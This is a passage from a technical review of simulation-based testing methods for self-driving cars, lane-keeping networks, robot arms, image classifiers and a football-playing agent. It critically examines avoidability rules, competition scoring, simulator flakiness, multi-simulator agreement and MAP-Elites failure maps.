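| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |

PAFOT caused a collision in about 80% of its scenarios at both speeds, but by this rule more than two-thirds of those collisions were unavoidable. Ghazal and colleagues suggest that in some runs it placed a car beside the ego vehicle and produced a burst of almost immediate crashes. PAFOT's score favours small distances and short scenarios, so it rewards such crashes.

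The comparison favours Teach-to-Crash, however, because its language model is prompted to produce avoidable collisions and receives the label for each recent crash, while PAFOT has neither advantage. A genetic algorithm with avoidability in its fitness function might do much better, but Ghazal and colleagues didn't test one. The result at 60 mph also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

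For two of the three methods, reducing the target speed by a fifth raised the avoidable share by 40 percentage points or more. Some of that increase may come from how the rule treats high speeds. The share also depends on the driver. When Ghazal and colleagues replaced the Traffic Manager with a neural-network driver at the 60 mph setting, the share for Teach-to-Crash rose from 39.8% to 84.1%. The avoidable share therefore can't serve as a fixed measure of how good a set of scenarios is.

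The rule can also label a collision avoidable when braking would make it worse. If another car hits the ego vehicle from behind on an open road, the clear distance ahead is large, so the second condition holds. Ghazal and colleagues can exclude such collisions in the simulator's settings. They describe their thresholds as heuristic and the label as weak evidence of a fault that developers could correct, which is fair. A better rule would compute which paths the car could have taken, as they recommend.

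Responsibility and avoidability give different answers in both directions:

| Situation | Is the car responsible? | Could it have avoided the collision in the last two seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| It turns left across a car with the right of way, but had room to stop | Yes | Yes |
| It follows too closely, and the car ahead stops dead | Yes | No |
| Another driver runs a stop sign, and it has room to stop | No | Yes |
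| A fast car hits it from behind while it waits at a stop line | No | No |

The second situation resembles Li and colleagues' pile-up, in which the car ahead of Apollo hit a stationary one. Apollo was travelling at 41 km/h and began to brake 7.3 metres away, when it needed 8.75 metres to stop. Ghazal and colleagues' formula would require about 11.5 metres, so Apollo braked too late under either calculation. Li and colleagues still hold Apollo responsible, arguing that a car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead, but in their illustration of the crash they describe Apollo as following at "a safe distance". They suggest steering into the next lane, which would make the crash avoidable under Ghazal and colleagues' first condition if there was enough space.

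Counting only the collisions Apollo is responsible for is more useful to a developer who wants a list of bugs, because each one points to something Apollo did wrong. But a car that keeps driving into road users who make mistakes is also a problem for a regulator or a passenger, even if it never breaks a traffic rule. A tester could count both kinds of collision, which would include all but the last of the four situations.

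Doing this well would take a lot of work. Huai and colleagues checked responsibility by hand for all 165 of DoppelTest's violating scenarios and all 1,109 from the random baseline. Ghazal and colleagues' formula labelled thousands of collisions automatically, but with the errors described above. A search also needs scores as it runs, so a rule that needs human review can filter the results afterwards but can't easily guide the search.

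## Lane-keeping systems: failures of the car, the simulator or the test

A lane-keeping system steers a car along its lane, and researchers usually test it on an empty road. With no other traffic, nobody has to decide who was responsible for a failure. But the failure may still be false, because the road may be impossible for any car to follow or the simulator may have caused the failure.

A common version of the task comes from a competition at the yearly workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT). Competing tools score by generating roads that make a simulated car leave its lane. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) uses the simulator BeamNG.tech, where the car has to drive the length of a flat two-lane road without leaving the right-hand lane. The road crosses a grass field on a sunny day.

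### From a list of numbers to a failure

The simulator receives each road as a list of points on a map 200 metres square, and the competition software draws a smooth curve through them. A tool can search over a different encoding, as long as it converts the result to points. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes how one entrant, WOGAN, encoded a road as five numbers that set how sharply it bends along successive stretches. Changing the first number rotates the rest of the road, which can carry it off the map or across itself, whereas moving a single point bends the road only near that point.

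The software accepts a road if it doesn't cross itself, has no overly sharp turns and fits on the map. It then runs the car and measures how much of it is outside the lane. The test fails if that share exceeds a set tolerance, which differs between the two drivers in the competition:

- BeamNG.AI knows the shape of the whole road in advance. It drives at up to 70 km/h and fails if more than 85% of the car is outside the lane.
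- Dave-2 is a neural network that steers from camera images. It drives at up to 25 km/h and fails if more than 10% of the car is outside.

BeamNG.AI can therefore pass with four-fifths of the car in the wrong lane, while Dave-2 fails if it drifts slightly over the line, so their failure counts aren't comparable. The tolerance also varies between studies. *Learning test generators* states the requirement as "always, at most 95% of the car is outside the lane", so a run that peaks at 90% passes there but fails in the competition.

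### Scoring variety

If the organisers only counted failures, a tool could score well by repeating one bend that makes the car leave the lane, so they score variety. For each failure, they look at the 30 metres of road before and after the car left the lane and measure four features: how many directions the road covers, its sharpest curvature, how much the steering varied and how close the car drove to the edge of the lane. They divide each feature into ten intervals, which gives a map of 10,000 cells. A tool's score is the number of cells its failures reach in a run, divided by the number that all the tools reached in all their runs.

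In 2023, each tool had three hours per run. These are the average results:

| Tool | Valid roads | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Failures, Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 96% | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 96% | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 53% | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 100% | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 98% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

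CRAG, the winner, uses combinations of road lengths and curvatures. RIGAA combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning.

The variety score was almost the same as the failure count. Dave-2 failed only about 73 times across all tools and runs, so two failures rarely landed in the same one of 10,000 cells. (The published table appears to have its two columns of scores swapped. Swapping them back implies that the 73 failures filled about 71 cells.) Biagiola and colleagues took this close match as a sign that the failures were quite diverse, but with so many cells, even fairly similar failures could have produced it.

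In *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, Biagiola and Klikovits (2024) kept the same task but changed how tools were scored. Half of the score still came from the map, and the other half came from grouping similar failures into clusters and measuring how many clusters a tool reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them.

| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Variety, BeamNG.AI | Failures, Dave-2 | Variety, Dave-2 | Final score |
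|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

BeamNG.AI failed on nearly half of OptAngle's roads, more than three times as often as on either rival's, but those failures were the least varied.

The newest edition of the contest, held in April 2026, asked tools to order existing tests so that the failing ones run early, rather than to generate roads (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). The 32,580 tests came from three evolutionary road generators. Only one tool entered. It reached the first failing test after 55 seconds of simulation on average, against 146 for a random order, but it produced no order for 35,659 of the 41,600 test suites, and the average leaves those out. The contest uses stored verdicts, so a tool gets credit for ranking a recorded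 failure early even if the failure would disappear on a second run. *SensoDat* (2024), which describes the stored tests, calls for research into that problem.

### Roads that no car should have to follow

The competition's three checks removed almost half of WOGAN's roads, but they cover only a road's shape and position, so a road that passes them can still be a bad test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three neural networks on similar roads. In BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane after a sharp curve, shortly before the end of the road. The researchers suggest that this might be because the road stops there. If so, the failure is weak evidence of how the car would drive on a road that continues.

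Sharp bends raise a similar doubt. Before the search, all three networks drove 16 trial roads with curvatures of up to 0.19 without leaving the lane. The search included sharper bends, and one example of its results includes failures at a curvature of about 0.32. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so if the unit is metres, the bend has a radius of about 3 metres. Most cars can't turn that tightly, so a failure there is weak evidence of a fault in the network, although a car might still cut a short bend of this kind without straying far from the lane.

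In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured invalid tests more directly, for image classifiers. They examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automated validators and 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and rejected the rest as unrecognisable as the kind of image the classifier was built for. Even the valid images didn't always keep their expected label. A search might bend a handwritten 5 until it becomes a clear 6, and the oracle would then record a failure when the classifier correctly answers "6".

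### The same test with a different result

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing in it has changed. The Dawn engineers had this problem with their spacecraft testbed, and driving simulators have it too. Possible causes include the order in which parallel parts of the program run and small rounding differences in the physics. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds image rendering to these.

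Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five set-ups. The competition set-up had one requirement. The others had four: stay in the lane, keep a distance from other cars, keep a distance from fixed objects, and reach the destination. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among these requirements:

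| Set-up | Tests | Tests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| SBFT competition (BeamNG, empty road) | 1,000 | 1% |
| BeamNG's driver, with traffic | 1,000 | 23–74% |
| CARLA's built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Pylot, a modular driving system, in CARLA | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Transfuser, a single neural network, in CARLA | 100 | 0–40% |

The first two set-ups use the same simulator and driver, so flakiness depends heavily on what is in the scenario. It stays low in the competition because the road is simple.

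However, the 1% is a share of all random roads, including those on which the car never came close to failing. Nine of the 1,000 roads changed verdict. If only 30 had ever caused a failure, those nine would be almost a third of them. A search also breeds new roads from those near the point of failure, where a small variation is more likely to change the verdict. The rate among the failures a search reports could therefore be much higher than 1%.

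*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of its tests flaky, depending on how it defined a failure, and discarded them. Amini and colleagues advise against discarding flaky tests. They watched videos of 40 and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared. In 28, the car behaved a little differently from run to run, as a real car might. In the other 11, the ego vehicle or another car became unstable, and the researchers would keep these too because they may reveal a real weakness in the controller. Their reason is less convincing for the eight tests in which the car suddenly began to turn around itself, since a fault in the link between simulator and controller could cause the same behavior.

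Rerunning tests also changes the failure count. In one comparison, random testing of Pylot found 19 violations of the distance requirement when each test ran once, and 66 when each test ran ten times and the worst result counted. Running each test only once will miss many failures that happen only some of the time.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each and found 40 of them potentially flaky. At one four-way stop, the car crossed safely in one run, got stuck facing another car in a second, hit that car in a third, and hit both it and a motorcyclist in a fourth. Their definition of flaky is broad and includes scenarios that fail in every run but with different numbers of violations. They found no flaky scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. But a simulator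 can be consistently wrong, and rerunning scenarios can't reveal that.

### Searching in two simulators at once

One way to look for such errors is to run the test in another simulator. Sorokin and colleagues built this into the search with a tool called MultiSim. They encoded a road as five angles and five segment lengths, and counted a failure when the car was more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane at any point. MultiSim runs each road in two simulators and has four objectives:

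- a large deviation from the lane centre in the first simulator
- a large deviation in the second
- a small difference between the two deviations
- a large distance from roads already in the archive

The study searched with each possible pair of three simulators (BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey) and checked a sample of the failures in the remaining one. The researchers reran each sampled failure five times and counted it as valid only if the car left the lane every time. They compared MultiSim with searches in one simulator, whose failures had to recur in both of the others, and with DSS, an earlier method that runs a separate search in each of two simulators and then swaps the tests between them.

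On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, against 65% for DSS and 47% for a single simulator. By this standard, more than half of the failures from a single-simulator search were false. But the results varied a lot by network and by pair of simulators, so a tester wouldn't know in advance which pair to choose. With BeamNG and Donkey, at least 98% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and for ViT, a transformer-based network. For TCP, which also uses the planned path, the same pair reached only 26%, while BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%.

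Searching with a pair of simulators can raise the share of failures that are valid without finding more valid failures. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, so the pair mainly saved the work of sorting out false ones. For TCP, two of the three pairs found more valid failures than any single simulator.

Running every road twice also takes time. The table shows how much of the time budget each method used before finding its first valid failure, with the range across simulators or pairs. The budget was six hours for DAVE-2 and ViT and three and a half hours for TCP.

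| Network | One simulator | DSS | MultiSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22–26% | 34–57% | 35–56% |
| ViT | 37–51% | 35–43% | 34–60% |
| TCP | 59–80% | 46–61% | 31–41% |

For DAVE-2, the best single simulator needed about 1 hour 20 minutes, and the pair of BeamNG and Donkey needed about 2 hours 20 minutes. For TCP, the pairs were faster, probably because so few of the single-simulator failures were valid. Each method had only six runs for ViT and TCP, and most of the differences in time aren't statistically significant.

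To save time, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree. MultiSim then skipped any road with a predicted chance of disagreement above 70%. Each cell shows the result without the predictor, then with it:

| Network | Valid failures per run | Share valid | Budget used before first valid failure |
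|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 → 25.3 | 98.5% → 92.9% | 39.7% → 34.0% |
| ViT | 15.5 → 15.8 | 98.1% → 97.9% | 34.2% → 43% |
| TCP | 4.1 → 8.3 | 25.9% → 44.3% | 40.6% → 39.8% |

Sorokin and colleagues report an average improvement of about 38%, but nearly all of it comes from TCP, where the number of valid failures doubled. The predictor barely changed that number for the other two networks, and for ViT it delayed the first valid failure. The times also exclude the ten earlier runs per network that supplied the training data.

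### Real failures that agreement discards

MultiSim counts a failure as valid only if every simulator reproduces it. On one road in the study, with three curves in 70 metres, the car leaves its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity, so the failure counts as invalid. That's correct if Udacity is the accurate simulator, but otherwise the rule discards a real failure that two simulators detected. The researchers noticed that Udacity's car steered less sharply than the others, so some disagreements may come from differences between the simulated cars.

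The requirement that the car fail all five reruns is also strict. If a car leaves its lane on a certain road 80% of the time, the chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the check would reject this dangerous road about two times out of three.

The predictor adds to the problem because it mostly expected disagreement on borderline roads, where the car neither clearly passed nor clearly failed. Skipping these roads removes many doubtful failures, but it also removes the mildest roads on which the car fails. Such roads are probably more common in the real world than extreme ones.

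*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) shows how many failures a test could discard by requiring two simulators to agree when one is much simpler than the other. The study ran 592 scenarios with two driving systems, each in a fast simulator and a detailed one. The fast simulators supply the exact positions of other road users and simplify the car's physics. The two simulators agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but nearly always because the car passed in both. The car failed in both in only 1.7% of scenarios. By the study's figures, the fast simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed ones, so requiring agreement would have discarded the rest.

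SimFusion also predicts disagreement, but it uses the prediction in the opposite way. It runs a scenario in the fast simulator only if it expects both to agree, and sends the doubtful ones to the detailed simulator. These are the average numbers of failures per run that the detailed simulator confirmed:

| Scenario | Fast only | Detailed only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
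| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion still misses failures when its prediction is wrong. The researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the highway tests failed. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when SimFusion predicts that the two simulators will agree.

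This approach suits a pair in which one simulator is clearly more realistic. The MultiSim study does not rank BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey by realism, so a tester using them would need other evidence, such as a drive on a test track, to settle a disagreement. A developer with little time could start with the failures that all the simulators reproduce and leave the disputed ones for later. Both studies compare simulators with each other rather than with a real car, so neither can show how often a failure found in only one simulator would also happen on the road.

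## Maps of failures in robots, image classifiers and game players

The lane-keeping competition used a map to count different failures after each tool finished searching. A quality-diversity search builds its map while it runs and uses it to select which tests to keep. Researchers call this kind of search failure illumination when it is used to show where and how a system fails.

An ordinary genetic algorithm breeds mostly from its best tests, so it tends to return many versions of the same few failures, as AV-Fuzzer did when testing Apollo. Rewarding tests for being different helps the search escape dead ends, but *AI-GAs* (2019), a proposal for algorithms that generate AI, notes that such searches still tend to return similar results. A Pareto search is also limited because it concentrates on the edge of the failure region.

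The worst case may also be uninformative. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that infers from a person's joystick movements which bottle they want and helps them grasp it. A search for the worst case would easily find a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. Few people would do that, and the case wouldn't show how unsteady an ordinary user can be before the robot picks the wrong bottle.

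### One test per cell

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, a search method in which tests compete only with similar tests. They credit the idea to earlier work, where it was illustrated by a single race between bacteria, butterflies and bears, which would never reveal the fastest bacterium.

The engineer first chooses a score and a few features to serve as the axes of a map. Dividing each axis into intervals produces a grid of cells, and each cell holds at most one test, called its elite. In a simplified version of the robot-arm task, the score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, and a test fails if that takes 10 seconds or more. The axes are the distance between two bottles and the amount of wobble in the person's steering. Suppose that random tests have filled seven of the nine cells, with these times:

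| | Small wobble | Medium wobble | Large wobble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles close together | 4 s | 7 s | 10 s |
| Medium distance | 3 s | empty | 8 s |
| Bottles far apart | 2 s | 4 s | empty |

MAP-Elites then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random, whatever its score, and copy the test in it.
2. Mutate the copy, for example by moving a bottle slightly.
3. Run the new test, record its time, and measure its two features to find its cell.
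4. Store the new test if the cell is empty or if the new test took longer than the elite. Otherwise, discard it.

Here are three possible mutants:

| Cell of the new test | Its time | Current elite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium distance, medium wobble | 5 s | none | Stored |
| Close together, medium wobble | 6 s | 7 s | Discarded |
| Far apart, small wobble | 3 s | 2 s | Replaces the elite |

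MAP-Elites stores the 3-second test because it is the slowest so far for steady users with widely spaced bottles. It discards the 6-second test because that test's cell already holds one at least as slow. A search that kept the seven slowest tests overall would store the 6-second test and discard the 3-second one.

The finished map has one failure, in the top right corner, and the times fall as the bottles move apart or the steering gets steadier. An engineer can use it to estimate how much wobble the robot tolerates at each distance. But each number is the longest time found in that cell, so most tests with close bottles and large wobble might still succeed.

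An unremarkable test in one cell can also lead to a good one elsewhere. In a task where small neural networks had to recognise patterns, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of several elites. Most parents came from nearby cells, but over many generations the lineages crossed large parts of the map. The best network MAP-Elites found was better than the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. This surprised Mouret and Clune, who described their data as preliminary. They thought it was probably because the task has many dead ends, which a varied search can escape more easily.

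### A robot arm that stops at the wrong bottle

In the full robot-arm study, nine numbers define a scenario with two bottles. Four give the bottles' positions within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres. The other five set how far the simulated user's path deviates sideways at different points, up to 5 centimetres. Wobble is the square root of the sum of the five squared deviations. A third possible axis, rationality, is a statistical estimate of how directly the user steers towards the bottle, on a scale from 0, for random steering, to 1,000.

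Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random search and with CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm that ForeSee uses. Each search ran 10,000 scenarios per trial, with five trials for each map. They placed the tests from the other two searches on the same grids afterwards. These are the average shares of cells filled:

| Map | Random | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
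| Distance and wobble, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance and wobble, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

MAP-Elites also had the highest total time across its elites, mainly because it had more of them. On the second map, the average elite took about 7.1 seconds with MAP-Elites, 7.6 with CMA-ES and 6.4 with random search. CMA-ES therefore found slightly slower tests on average, but in fewer kinds of situation.

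Random search did poorly because random scenarios don't spread evenly over the map. A path is nearly straight only if all five deviations are small. The chance that five random deviations all stay within 1 centimetre is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so 10,000 random scenarios would contain only about three such paths. MAP-Elites can reach them by making small changes to fairly straight paths it has already stored.

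The most surprising failure came from those straight paths: even with nearly perfect steering, the robot chose the wrong bottle if one stood close behind the other. On its way to the far bottle, the arm approached the near one and stopped there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had expected the robot to choose the wrong bottle when the user steered badly, and it did that too.

The researchers traced the problem to the robot's cost function, which estimates how much effort remains to reach each bottle. The cost is constant at a distance and falls once the robot's hand gets close, so passing the near bottle made the robot overestimate the chance that the user wanted that bottle. The simulated user also pushed more gently when the hand was near the next point on the path, and the robot's own command cancelled that weak push. When the researchers removed the falling part of the cost, the arm reached the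 right bottle in both examples they had examined.

A real user could also free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go. The failure is still a defect, since the user shouldn't have to work against the robot, but how long the arm stays stuck depends partly on the simulated user. The researchers reproduced some scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick, so those failures aren't purely simulator errors.

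Neither axis on these maps measures whether the bottles stand in a column. Suppose two tests both have bottles 10 centimetres apart and a steady user. In the first, the bottles stand side by side and the arm succeeds in 3 seconds. In the second, one stands behind the other and the arm gets stuck. Both belong in the same cell, so the map keeps only the second. An engineer who read the map without replaying the test might conclude that 10 centimetres is too close, although the spacing may be fine. An axis for alignment would put the two tests in separate cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis recommend starting with a few axes, studying the failures, adding axes for what they reveal, and searching again.

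An axis can also preserve failures that the score doesn't reward. In another experiment, the researchers tested a simpler control method that weights the robot's command at 60% and the user's at 40%. If the user steers left around an obstacle and the robot steers right, the combined movement can go straight into it. One of the map's axes recorded whether the arm hit the obstacle. Without that axis, a slow test with no collision could have replaced a quicker test with one, because the map keeps the slowest test in each cell.

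### Axes chosen by people

Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, used a more systematic way to choose axes. For a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, three of the researchers looked at sample images and wrote down the features that seemed to distinguish them. They rated 630 images on those features, then looked for measurements that matched the ratings:

| Feature | Best measurement | Correlation with ratings |
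|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Distance between successive parts of the digit | 0.90 |
| Boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Rotation | Slope of a line fitted to the digit | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness because no measurement captured it. The raters had agreed on it only 66% of the time, even when neighbouring ratings counted as agreement. The procedure makes the axes understandable, but it can find only features that people notice, and a network might fail because of a pixel pattern that no rater would name.

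The DeepHyperion tool then runs MAP-Elites on pairs of these features. It scores each image by the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, and the search favors lower scores. If the network gives a handwritten 5 a confidence of 0.48 for "5" and 0.45 for "6", the score is 0.03, and the network has almost misclassified the digit. If the values are 0.40 and 0.55, the score is −0.15, and the network has misclassified it.

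The researchers started every search from images of the digit 5 and let it run for an hour, 30 times per pair of axes. The network, the score and the mutations stayed the same. These are the average numbers of misclassified images per run:

| Axes | Misclassified images |
|---|---|
| Rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
| Discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| Rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |

Changing the axes changed the count by a factor of six, probably because the axes determine which images stay in the archive and become parents. On the map of rotation and boldness, thin digits that lean left often fail, and they occupy their own cells. MAP-Elites selects parents from all filled cells with equal probability, so a map with many failing elites produces many failing offspring.

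The choice of features also changes which kinds of failure an engineer can see. The map of discontinuity and boldness has one group of failures among thin, broken digits and another among bold digits whose strokes close into a loop. The map of rotation and discontinuity mixes thin and bold digits in the same cells, so it can't separate failures by boldness. Some of the bold fives resemble a 6 or a 9, and a person might read them the same way as the network. Those would be false failures of the kind that Riccio and Tonella measured in their study of invalid images.

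For comparison, an earlier search called DeepJanus found about 43 misclassified images per run, and DLFuzz, which alters pixels directly, found 111. Comparing raw counts favours DeepHyperion because it keeps breeding new images from failures, but it also reached more cells than either of the other two on all three maps.

DeepHyperion also tested the lane-keeping network Dave-2. It scored each test as half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. For the map's axes, the researchers used two features of the road (the number of turns and the radius of the sharpest bend) and two of the driving (the variation in steering and the car's average position in the lane). They ran the search ten times for each pair of axes, with each run lasting ten hours.

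Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell as high-risk if more than 80% of the tests generated in it failed and the lower confidence limit was above 65%. With a 95% confidence interval, a cell where every test failed would need at least eight tests to qualify. Two maps had a clear high-risk region, one combining lane position with variation in steering and the other combining lane position with the sharpest bend. The map with only the two road features had no such region. The researchers suggest that features of the driving may explain failures better than features of the road.

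That conclusion is weaker than it appears, because both successful maps used lane position, which is closely related to the score. A car that drives near the edge of its lane throughout the test is already close to failing. An engineer can also count a road's turns before the test, but can measure the car's average position only afterwards. The map of road features was less striking but still useful, because it showed that the number of turns and the sharpest bend weren't enough to predict where this car would fail.

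The 80% figure counts tests that the search generated, and many of those used slightly changed versions of roads on which the car had already failed or nearly failed. So it doesn't estimate how often the car would fail on all roads with the same features either.

### Three meanings of an empty cell

A blank area on a map of failures can easily look like a safe area. Three different situations can produce it:

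- The search tried tests with those features, and the system passed them all. MAP-Elites would store one of these tests, but a map that displays only failures leaves the cell blank. The lane-keeping competition counted failures this way.
- No test can have those features. Two bottles, for instance, can't stand 0 centimetres apart if distance runs from centre to centre.
- Such tests are possible, but the search never produced one.

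According to Mouret and Clune, a cell in a complete archive can be empty because no possible solution belongs there or because the search failed to find one. The robot-arm results show how many possible cells a search can miss. On the map of distance and rationality, random search left about 78% of cells empty. MAP-Elites filled 62.8% of the map, so at least half of the cells that random search left empty were possible to fill. The study can't show how many of the remaining 37% were impossible and how many MAP-Elites also missed.

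A map can also miss failures that lie beyond the ends of its axes. DeepHyperion set the range of each axis from the lowest and highest values that any of the compared tools had reached. A road with a sharper bend than any tool had produced would lie outside the map and wouldn't appear as a blank cell. In the robot-arm study, many elites were at the upper limit of the rationality axis, which suggests that the researchers had set that limit too low.

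A tester can find out why some cells are empty by trying to build tests for them by hand. This may show that a cell's features can't occur together. If the tester does build a test, MAP-Elites can breed others from it. A filled cell with only passing tests is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have run just one test there.

### Football positions where a weaker player does better

A football program can get a bad result without making a mistake, because some positions are hopeless from the start. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) therefore checked whether another program could have done better. Their method, MADRID, tests TiZero, a program trained for 45 days that separately controls each of a team's ten outfield players in simulated eleven-a-side games.

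A scenario gives the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players, or 42 numbers. The ball's position provides two of the map's three axes, which divide the field into 160 cells. The third axis is a reference player, chosen from 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple programs built into the game. The map has 160 × 51, or 8,160 cells.

The score is an estimate of regret, meaning how much worse TiZero did than the best possible player would have done:

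estimated regret = reference's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself

A side gets 1 if it scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. Play ends at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game. The same starting position can produce these results:

| Reference's result | TiZero's result | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | No goal | 1 |
| No goal | Concedes | 1 |
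| Scores | Concedes | 2 |
| Concedes | Concedes | 0 |

The last row keeps hopeless positions from counting as failures in the map, much as an avoidability rule excludes collisions that no driver could prevent. But it also excludes positions where TiZero and the reference make the same mistake. This is a real risk because 48 of the 51 references are earlier versions of TiZero and probably make some of the same mistakes.

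Chance can also create false failures. The game is partly random, so MADRID averages four repeats. If the reference and TiZero each have an even chance of scoring from some position, and nobody scores otherwise, the true difference between them is zero. But in one test out of 256, on average, the reference scores in all four repeats and TiZero in none. The estimated regret is then 1. MAP-Elites keeps the highest estimate in each cell, so it tends to preserve such lucky results. Rerunning the final elites with new random numbers would expose many of them.

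From entirely random positions, TiZero did slightly better on average than the references. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID selected, a reference that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. In about 70%, the reference scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. Because the search selected these positions for high regret, the percentages don't show how often TiZero would make mistakes in an ordinary match. MADRID also places players freely, so some of the positions might never arise in an ordinary match.

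Samvelyan and colleagues also tested what mutation adds to the map by comparing MADRID with a search that kept the same archive but filled it with new random positions instead of mutated elites. This search almost matched MADRID at first, then fell behind. Keeping the best random position for each cell therefore gave much of the early progress, but later progress depended on improving positions already in the archive.

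When the researchers watched the highest-scoring positions, they saw several mistakes. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also shot from narrow angles when moving towards the centre would have given a better chance. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who walked with the ball could get past three of them and score.

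No axis of the map records which of these mistakes TiZero made. A bad pass and an own goal can start from the same part of the field, and the same offside error can appear in dozens of cells. The map shows where the ball was when TiZero did badly, but an engineer has to watch the play to find out why.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search drops the failure score and selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. As *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) describes it, the program turns each candidate's behaviour into a list of numbers and finds its nearest neighbours among current and stored candidates. The novelty score is the average distance to those neighbours. If the three nearest are at distances of 1, 2 and 6, the score is 3. A candidate that behaves almost the same as its neighbours scores close to 0, even if its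 behaviour is dangerous.

In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), evolution driven by task performance concentrated on part of the range of behaviours possible for a group of robots, while novelty search covered that range much more evenly. The user must still decide which differences in behaviour matter. If the user includes features unrelated to the task, the search can spend its time on harmless variations. Mouret and Clune add that a population can move from one kind of behaviour to another and back again, because the search comes to favour areas it has neglected for a while.

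*EvoDriver* (2026) uses novelty search to test self-driving cars. It evolves a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules for choosing actions, to control another vehicle. The search rewards trees that make the car under test respond in new ways. It found test cases that revealed undesirable behaviour in traffic situations including a merging lane and an angled junction.

The developers present this as a way to avoid designing a separate score for each kind of danger, and to reduce the bias that such scores introduce. This helps when nobody knows what to look for. But the car's response can be new without being unsafe, such as slowing down slightly earlier than in any previous test. Someone still needs an oracle to pick out the failures afterwards, and the choice of how to measure differences brings back some of the developer's bias.

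### Favouring promising parents

MAP-Elites gives every filled cell the same chance of supplying a parent, including cells where the system passed easily. Favouring elites that are close to failure, or whose offspring are likely to stay in the archive, might be more efficient. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, tested this idea with a related algorithm that has no fixed cells and keeps a candidate if it is far enough from others that perform at least as well.

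They first looked for early signs that a parent's offspring would last. Parents with few generations of ancestors were more likely to produce offspring that entered the archive, but those with many were more likely to produce offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. A search that rewards quick entry could therefore favour the wrong parents if the aim is lasting variety.

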